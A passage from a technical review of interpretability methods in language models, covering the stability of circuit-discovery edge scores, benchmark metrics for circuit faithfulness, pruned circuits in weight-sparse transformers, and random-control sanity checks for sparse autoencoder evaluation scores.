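It is unclear how much, if at all, the circuit error depends on the circuit. The five configurations that use patching all have an error of 0.20 on Greater-Than and 0.69 on IOI. Their KL divergences also agree to two digits within each task, although the circuits have between 3 and 23 edges. The errors change noticeably only with the replacement value. For example, two configurations found the same six edges for IOI, but their errors are 0.69 and 0.82.

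This pattern would appear if the circuits contributed almost nothing and the ablated remainder of the model determined the answers. Measuring the error of an empty circuit under each replacement value would test this. If that error is also about 0.20 on Greater-Than, the matching errors don't show that several different circuits do the task equally well.

### The pool of edges and the amount of noise

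In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. The 330 resulting circuits varied a lot, but together they used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%). Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Méloux and colleagues note that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, and that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

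They also replaced the corrupted prompts with noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and found that the overlap between circuits in GPT-2 small varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of around 0.2. In their view, changing the amplitude changes the question being asked, because small and large disturbances may involve different components. They advise reporting results over a range of amplitudes, which is also sensible if the amplitude is an arbitrary setting.

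### A more stable way to score edges

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation moved by the same amount at every step between the two inputs. An activation may in fact do most of its moving in a region where it has no effect on M. Their method, CEAP, uses a quantity called conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change at that step:

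CEAP(e) = Σᵢ Σₖ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂aᵢ · [aᵢ(xᵏ⁺¹) − aᵢ(xᵏ)]

Their counterexample to EAP-IG has two branches whose outputs add up to M, and an input that moves from 0 to 3:

| | Branch 1: change in activation | Branch 1: gradient | Branch 2: change in activation | Branch 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Input from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Input from 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

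Branch 1 changes M by 2/3 and branch 2 changes it by 1. CEAP multiplies within each row and adds the products, which gives exactly these values. EAP-IG scores branch 1 at 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and branch 2 at 3 × 1/3, or 1, so it ranks the weaker branch first. (Wu and colleagues print both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.) They also prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the branches' outputs simply add up. In a transformer, later layers take earlier layers' outputs as input, so the proof gives reason to expect better rankings there but doesn't guarantee them.

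To test this, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They did this separately for each sentence template and for many circuit sizes. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped with each other more than those found with EAP-IG did, or about as much.

Stability alone would be a poor goal, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary edges would have a perfect Jaccard index. Wu and colleagues therefore checked faithfulness too. They found that CEAP makes the choice of edges more repeatable, but that the two methods don't differ consistently in faithfulness. They suggest that patching the excluded edges changes the path the remaining activations take, so neither method's score quite describes the circuit in operation.

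### Circuits for different sentence templates

If a model processes differently worded prompts in different ways, their circuits will differ whatever scoring formula is used. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and in the smaller Pythia model. The IOI result in GPT-2 small is less secure because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the graph, had a mean unfaithfulness above 0.2.

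This is consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits for paraphrased prompts, because their comparison differed in at least three respects.

- Méloux and colleagues found each circuit by averaging over a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues found one circuit per prompt. Suppose that two templates use entirely separate edges. Every dataset that mixes them half and half will give both sets of edges a middling average, and the procedure will keep returning the same combined circuit. The overlap between datasets is then high, although the overlap between templates is zero.
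- The near-zero overlap is for subject-verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning, while the agreement templates differ in grammar. In "The books from the shops", the verb has to agree with the first noun, and in "The books that the shop", the next verb has to agree with the second. The two groups of templates may simply reflect where the relevant noun is, though that is a guess.

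Wu and colleagues argue from the template results that, because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, or to predict how changing a circuit will affect prompts of an unfamiliar form. Their example uses two prompts whose circuits had an overlap of 0.126. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right form of the verb a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With only the prompt's own circuit, this difference was 0.07. With the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", it was −0.22, meaning the wrong form was more probable. The first prompt's circuit worked much better on the second prompt, where it kept a difference of 0.26 out of the original 0.35.

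They also checked whether sparser models use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, cutting the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average overlap between the templates' circuits from 0.306 to 0.342. The overlap between unrelated tasks also rose, and two ordinary dense models had higher values (0.369 and 0.375).

They propose to fix this by defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The definition would then depend on the model instead of on human intuition, but it would also depend on the discovery settings, since changing the aggregation method or circuit size can change whether two prompts appear to share a circuit.

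### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this from a copying task. The model sees a sequence like A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to output D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. For each condition, they extracted three circuits with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output.

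In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.385, and pairs from different bands had a mean of 0.366. These circuits have hundreds or thousands of edges, and in every model above 70 million parameters they keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The instability that Méloux and colleagues found therefore also occurs with methods other than EAP, and in accurate circuits with many edges.

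The gap between 0.385 and 0.366 is small but statistically reliable, and it could mean that the model processes rare and common words differently. To check, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and tested the result on every band. The gain from the unique edges on other bands ranged from 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges helped very little. Only 1–2% of the unique edges appeared in all three extractions from their band, so most look like by-products of the procedure.

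The edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in models above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71%. A researcher who keeps only the edges that appear every time will therefore discard some that the computation depends on.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their procedure separated the two. On the copying task, the procedure could reliably detect accuracy advantages of about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

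This result shows that a low Jaccard index is not enough to conclude that a model uses different mechanisms. That may well apply to the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues, which come from nearly the same prompts. But it doesn't explain away the template results, because changing the template changes the structure of the prompt, while changing the frequency of words does not. The senators circuit also failed the test that the frequency circuits passed, giving the wrong answer on the other prompt. This failure comes from a single pair of prompts, but Rai and colleagues saw similar failures when they tested circuits for one variant of IOI on another.

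How much overlap a researcher needs depends on the claim they want to make. Claiming that particular edges carry out the task requires high overlap under resampling. The claim that two groups of prompts share a mechanism can hold even when overlap is low, if the circuits work on each other's prompts, and it seems less sensitive to the settings. Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of the copying circuits by a factor of two to three, but the ratio of gains by at most 5.5 percentage points.

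### Averaging over circuit size

Circuit size is the one discovery setting that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues largely removes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, MIB's two measures are:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best.

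Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the benchmark approximates them by joining its ten measured points with straight lines. Outperforming the model improves a circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score.

Integrating over circuit size removes the need for a cut-off, but it gives little weight to small circuits. Most published circuits are small, because people want to understand them, yet circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range, while those with more than 50% make up half. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, which looks almost perfect and is the same as the score of EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 small.

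This may partly explain an apparent conflict between two results. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average performance in MIB. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. Those circuits contained roughly 3–9% of the edges, and circuits in that size range have little effect on CMD. The two results also come from different tasks and output measures.

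Circuit size needs a definition when some methods select edges and others select whole components. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. Methods that select components score much worse under this rule, and Mueller and colleagues think the rule is the likely reason.

The replacement value is also a setting. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it scores edges with activations from the other prompt and 0.29 when it uses mean activations. Random circuits score 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark tests every circuit with activations from the other prompt, which favours methods that search in the same way.

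Exact edge scores don't solve the problem either. Patching every edge individually gives the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scores 0.49, while EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02. The exact method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer prompts, which may have worsened its results. It also measures the effect of removing one edge while all the others are intact, whereas a circuit test removes thousands at once.

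CPR and CMD measure only how well a method's circuits perform, so two runs can have the same CMD but share few edges. A researcher who wants to say which edges are in the circuit also has to report how much the edges overlap under resampling.

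## Pruned circuits that also score well on a nonsense task

A researcher can search directly for the smallest set of parts that does the task well, instead of scoring edges one at a time. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models trained to be easy to interpret. Jacob Drori repeated the work on small models in the Anthropic Fellows Program. He reports in his LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), that the search also finds small, accurate circuits for a task that makes no sense.

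### Sparse training and pruning

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few channels (single coordinates of the residual stream), which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

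Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model separately for each task:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.
2. Hold each switched-off node at its mean activation over the pretraining text.
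3. Train the switches to lower a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Find the number of nodes that exactly reaches the target loss, normally 0.15.

The task loss is cross-entropy, the average over prompts of −ln(probability of the right answer). A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer on a typical prompt.

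At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts ordinary code about as well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

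Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly in edges, meaning non-zero weights, and sparse training lowers that count almost by definition. If 100 neurons each read from the same 100 channels, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them, while a model that keeps 1 weight in 100 has about 100. Having fewer edges makes a circuit easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a separate circuit for each task.

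Drori counted nodes, which avoids this effect, and the result mostly held. He trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the number of non-zero weights varied between models, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

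Drori also tried zeros as the replacement value. In all but one of his comparisons, zeros gave smaller circuits than means at the same loss, usually much smaller, so he used zeros from then on. A commenter on the post was surprised because they had generally found the opposite.

### The nonsense task

In Drori's pronoun task, the model has to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she" and "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". The nonsense version requires "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, so "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when". The training stories gave the model no reason to learn this rule.

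Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which Drori equates with an accuracy above 95%. The loss is computed over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit has to make these odd words more likely than every other word. Pruning produced this behaviour only by switching off other nodes, without changing any weights.

The real task needs only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds this somewhat reassuring, and circuit size does carry some information about whether the model learned the task. But when activations were replaced with means, the circuits for the real task had about 100 nodes. The nonsense circuit found with zeros had only 30, so a reader who saw only its size couldn't tell which kind of task it came from.

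The control is also partly meaningful, because the model already uses the difference between male and female names to predict "he" and "she", and the nonsense circuit can reuse it. Pruning only had to create the link from gender to "when" and "is". A stricter control would split the names into two groups at random, so that gender no longer helped.

The tasks are also easy to fit. Drori used only ten names, each with two possible answers, so a full set of answers contains 10 bits of information. Specifying a choice of 10 nodes out of, say, 10,000 takes about 111 bits, and specifying 30 takes about 291. There are therefore far more possible choices of nodes than possible sets of answers, although some sets of answers may not be produced by any choice of nodes. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masking did well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

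### Where pruned circuits differ from the model

For the real tasks, Drori compared the pruned model with the full one. An attention head has query and key nodes, which determine where it attends, and value nodes, which determine what it copies. On the pronoun task, one head in the full model attended strongly from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head had no query or key nodes left, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore left out the step in which the full model locates the name.

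A node can also play a different role in a pruned circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for the question-mark task, one node separates questions from statements, but in the full model its activation on the last token doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

The clearest failure came from a simplified version of the IOI task, with prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names have opposite genders, and two rules give the right answer on all of these:

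- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. One of the sparse models, with 3,072 channels, got 89% of opposite-gender prompts right and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starting points and prompt orders, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

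The second rule may also exist in the full model as a weaker mechanism that the first usually outweighs. That would fit the drop from 89% to 81%, although same-gender prompts could be harder for other reasons. If the second rule does exist there, pruning found a real mechanism, but a researcher would still be wrong to report the circuit as the way the model does the task.

A circuit that passes such a test isn't necessarily faithful either. Georg Lange, discussing another interpretability method, points out that you can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. Both give the same answer for every input, but they use different steps.

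### How layer normalisation makes a small circuit look sufficient

Layer normalisation rescales a transformer's residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, and again before the model computes the logits. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the model divides every number in the residual stream vector by the root mean square of all of them. Switching off some nodes changes this divisor, which changes how much the remaining nodes contribute.

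Suppose that many nodes together write 10 units in the direction of the right answer, and a circuit keeps a tenth of them:

| | Written towards the right answer | Divisor | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Circuit with its own divisor | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Circuit with the full model's divisor | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

With its own divisor, the circuit appears to do the whole job, although it supplies only a tenth of the signal.

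Drori found that the vector entering the last normalisation is smaller in pruned models. He then froze the divisors by recording them in the full model and reusing them in the pruned one. This made the circuits much larger at a given loss, so their small size had depended heavily on the rescaling. The same effect may help explain why zeros gave smaller circuits than means, because a mean leaves a constant in the stream and probably keeps the divisor larger.

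Freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with 3,072 channels, circuits pruned with frozen divisors did better on same-gender prompts than ordinary circuits did. In the model with 1,024 channels they did worse, which surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then reused them for all 100 runs. A lucky or unlucky choice of settings could therefore have affected every run for one model, so the 100 runs are not fully independent.

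After choosing the nodes, Gao and colleagues rescale the final logits with a fitted multiplier and offset, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. They write that it is unclear whether this step is principled in general. A circuit that favours the right one of two answers by only 0.2 logits on every prompt has a loss of 0.60 and misses the target. Multiplying its logits by 10 lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target.

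### Why optimising a score makes it weaker evidence

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the concern that ablation may put a model into unnatural states. They argue that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen without looking at the score, but pruning searches for the exceptional cases in which these states help.

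Suppose the side effects of ablation change the logit difference by a normally distributed amount with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Only about 2% of circuits would benefit, but the best of 256 independent candidates would gain about 0.8 on average. Gao and colleagues run 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each model and task, and each job adjusts thousands of switches, so their search is far more thorough than picking the best of 256 candidates.

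Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting models' weights into simpler components, reports similar problems and describes how they can arise. The search can remove very important nodes whose effects cancel out, which leaves the score unchanged and hides that part of the computation.

A given loss is therefore better evidence when nobody selected the circuit to achieve it. Wang and colleagues didn't choose the IOI heads by their faithfulness, so the circuit's 87% faithfulness score is stronger evidence than it would have been if they had.

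*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also optimises the replacement value, setting each ablated component to the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. It argues that this is in a certain sense the canonical choice. This ensures that any remaining damage doesn't come from a badly chosen constant. The method finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations do. But Drori's switch from mean ablation to zero ablation also gave smaller circuits at the same loss, and he now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful.

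Drori expects attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another on a given prompt, to be more faithful than his circuits because researchers don't prune them directly for low loss, but he says this should be checked. Other training goals can also cause distortions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder, a tool used to build such graphs, on a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder matched the model's outputs but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, omitting the intermediate steps.

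### What the replication leaves standing

Drori's results show that low loss and small size aren't enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. The circuits published by Gao and colleagues could still be faithful, since they were found under different settings. Drori got the nonsense circuit and the same-gender failures in two-layer models by replacing pruned activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their means, mostly in eight-layer models.

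Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the pruned circuit's loss. When they ablated only the circuit from the full network, performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that it uses them as the circuit does. Removing the nodes that detect names would ruin performance on the pronoun task whichever account of how the model finds the name is correct.

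Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit provides better evidence. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as though it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that existed only because of the search would be unlikely to predict a new error in the full model. But Gao and colleagues chose this circuit for its apparent simplicity and cleaned it up by hand, so it is weak evidence of how faithful a typical pruned circuit is.

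Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires, among other things, that any activation the researcher calls irrelevant can be swapped for its value on another input without hurting performance. In early experiments, they found this requirement alone much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models is harder to assess. Both kinds went through the same search, so the ratio is inflated only if pruning can exploit sparse models more easily. This is possible because a sparse model is wider than a dense one with the same number of non-zero weights, so it has more nodes to choose from. Running the nonsense task on both kinds of model, with means as the replacement value, would help to test this. If the nonsense circuits were also 16 times smaller in sparse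 models, the ratio would be weak evidence about what the models had learned.

Drori stresses that he found a flaw in the pruning and has little to say about sparse training itself. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), supports this distinction. It examines single weights rather than pruned circuits, in one of Gao and colleagues' models and in a sparse and a dense model from Drori. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have an understandable function, which is not true of the dense model. Gao and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to Drori.

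### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

Drori tried to measure faithfulness directly by ranking the full model's nodes according to how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then checking how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined did badly. But many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning, and he suspects they act like constants that keep activations in their normal range. A circuit could reasonably leave such nodes out, so he doubts the measure captures faithfulness.

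The commenter who described the cancelling nodes proposes changing the ablation instead. A normal test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so the search can find a circuit that works only under that one combination. In the proposed test, the analyst picks the nodes to keep, and the others are ablated either at random or by an adversary, a second optimisation that looks for the subset with the highest loss. If a circuit depends on two ablated nodes cancelling, the adversary can restore one of them and make the circuit fail. The commenter says this also removes the need to freeze layer normalisation.

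An unrestricted adversary could choose a different subset for every prompt, exploiting random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. The batch size and the adversary's strength then become analysis settings too.

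## Sparse autoencoder scores and the random controls that nearly match them

Pruning searches for a circuit among a model's own neurons and channels. Many researchers instead start by rewriting the model's activations in units that are easier to understand, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how well its units match recognisable concepts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers computed these scores for SAEs and language models with random weights, and some of these scored nearly as well as the trained ones.

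### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions interfere little because only a few concepts are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has two parts:

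- The encoder computes f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where x is the activation and W, b and c are learned. The result f has one number for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, which is that feature's strength. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so most features are off.
- The decoder computes x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. It multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to the constant vector b.

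Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises active features, but it also makes their strengths too small. If a single feature should have a strength of 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features on each token, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest ones across a batch of tokens, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct x on their own.

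The analyst's two main settings are the size of the dictionary and its sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary 32 times as large has 73,728 features, and at an L0 of 160, about 0.2% of them are active on an average token. More active features generally make the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret, so two SAEs can be compared fairly only if their L0 is similar.

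### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance directly measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. The score is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction errors matter to the language model. The researcher replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures the model's loss on ordinary text:

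loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

This is the normalised score again, with the ablated model as the zero point. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ablate with zeros.

If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 with the SAE and to 12 with ablation, the score is 1 − 0.3/9, or 96.7%. If ablation raises the loss only to 7, the same SAE scores 1 − 0.3/4, or 92.5%, and the missing share more than doubles, from 3.3% to 7.5%. A loss of 12 is also a very weak baseline, because a model that gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a lower loss, 10.8.

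An SAE can get a respectable score without using its dictionary. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3, but rises to 12 when we replace the activations with zeros and to 7 when we replace them with their mean. An SAE whose features are all off, and whose constant vector b equals the mean, then recovers (12 − 7)/(12 − 3) of the loss, or 56%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no ablation. It is the amount of training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. For their largest SAE on GPT-4, this was about 10% of GPT-4's training compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%.

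This measure makes it easier to judge how much a small rise in loss matters, but it depends on the assumed relation between loss and compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is equivalent to cutting compute to 15% of its original value, or to 39% if the exponent is −0.1.

### Interpretability, probing and editing scores

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with features that nobody understands, so researchers also score the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used three such scores.

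The automated interpretability score tests whether a short description predicts when a feature is active. A language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 200 randomly chosen features, so guessing would give 0.5.

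Sparse probing tests whether a single feature matches a known concept, such as the language or sentiment of a text. The researcher finds the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Causal editing is scored with the RAVEL benchmark. The researcher takes a token such as "Paris", replaces some of its feature strengths with those of "Tokyo" and decodes the result. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A training procedure chooses which features to swap, so this score involves a search, as pruning does.

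### Three SAEs with random parts

If these scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a trained SAE should clearly beat one that could not learn them. Korznikov and colleagues built three controls of this kind. In each, they restricted one part of the SAE and trained the rest normally on 500 million tokens:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
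- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random, so each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. Training sets only the feature's threshold and its decoder direction.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the feature directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It can therefore turn by at most 37 degrees.

The idea for the soft-frozen control came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, most of the SAE's directions had barely moved, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training.

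The abstract reports three close matches between trained SAEs and controls: 0.90 and 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 for causal editing. The controls in these pairs are not the same, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
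|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, while the 0.73 for editing and the interpretability score come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control comes that close on all three scores. Picking the best control for each score is a fair way to test whether a high value on that score is enough to show that the features are meaningful, but it doesn't show that any one random SAE is as good as a trained one.

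The word "match" also understates how often the trained SAEs did better than the controls. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two 30 times on each score, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

### How random the controls are

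The soft-frozen control can still learn partial matches to true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any of the control's directions, which rules out a close match. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move every direction much closer to a useful one.

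When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. At a limit of 0.95, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a new target. When the directions cannot move at all, the score is 0.55.

The interpretability and probing results need a different caution, because neither score uses the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He shuffled its decoder directions among the features, and separately replaced its weights with random ones while keeping L0 the same:

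| SAE | Sparse probing, five features | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins editing but leaves the interpretability and probing scores unchanged. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have trained encoders, so their high scores on these two measures show that an encoder can learn informative features around random directions. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these scores, and it does worse, with a probing score of 0.64 and only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

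The random SAE still does surprisingly well at probing. It scores 68% on a scale where guessing is 0% and the original SAE is 100%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses the best ones.

Causal editing also has a misleading zero point, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for leaving the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen decoders failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing, but its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The controls on Llama and on the later Gemma layer all score between 0.48 and 0.53, so they may be close to the trained SAEs only because none of the edits worked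 well.

### High explained variance with few true features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

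Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which makes the low percentage less surprising. The chance that a feature was active on a given example ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. With the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE that finds only these features misses most of the dictionary. Capturing their activations raises its explained variance but doesn't help someone looking for a rare concept.

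In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. Differences in frequency can't explain this failure. Many different dictionaries can approximate the same activations when there are so many directions to choose from in a space of 100 dimensions.

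TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this version, so the problem was solvable. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the controls' scores were about as close to TopK's as to those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute its success to the simplified data. The artificial features were active independently of one another, which is unlikely in a language model. However, the SAEs other than TopK also recovered features poorly on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

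### SAEs trained on random transformers

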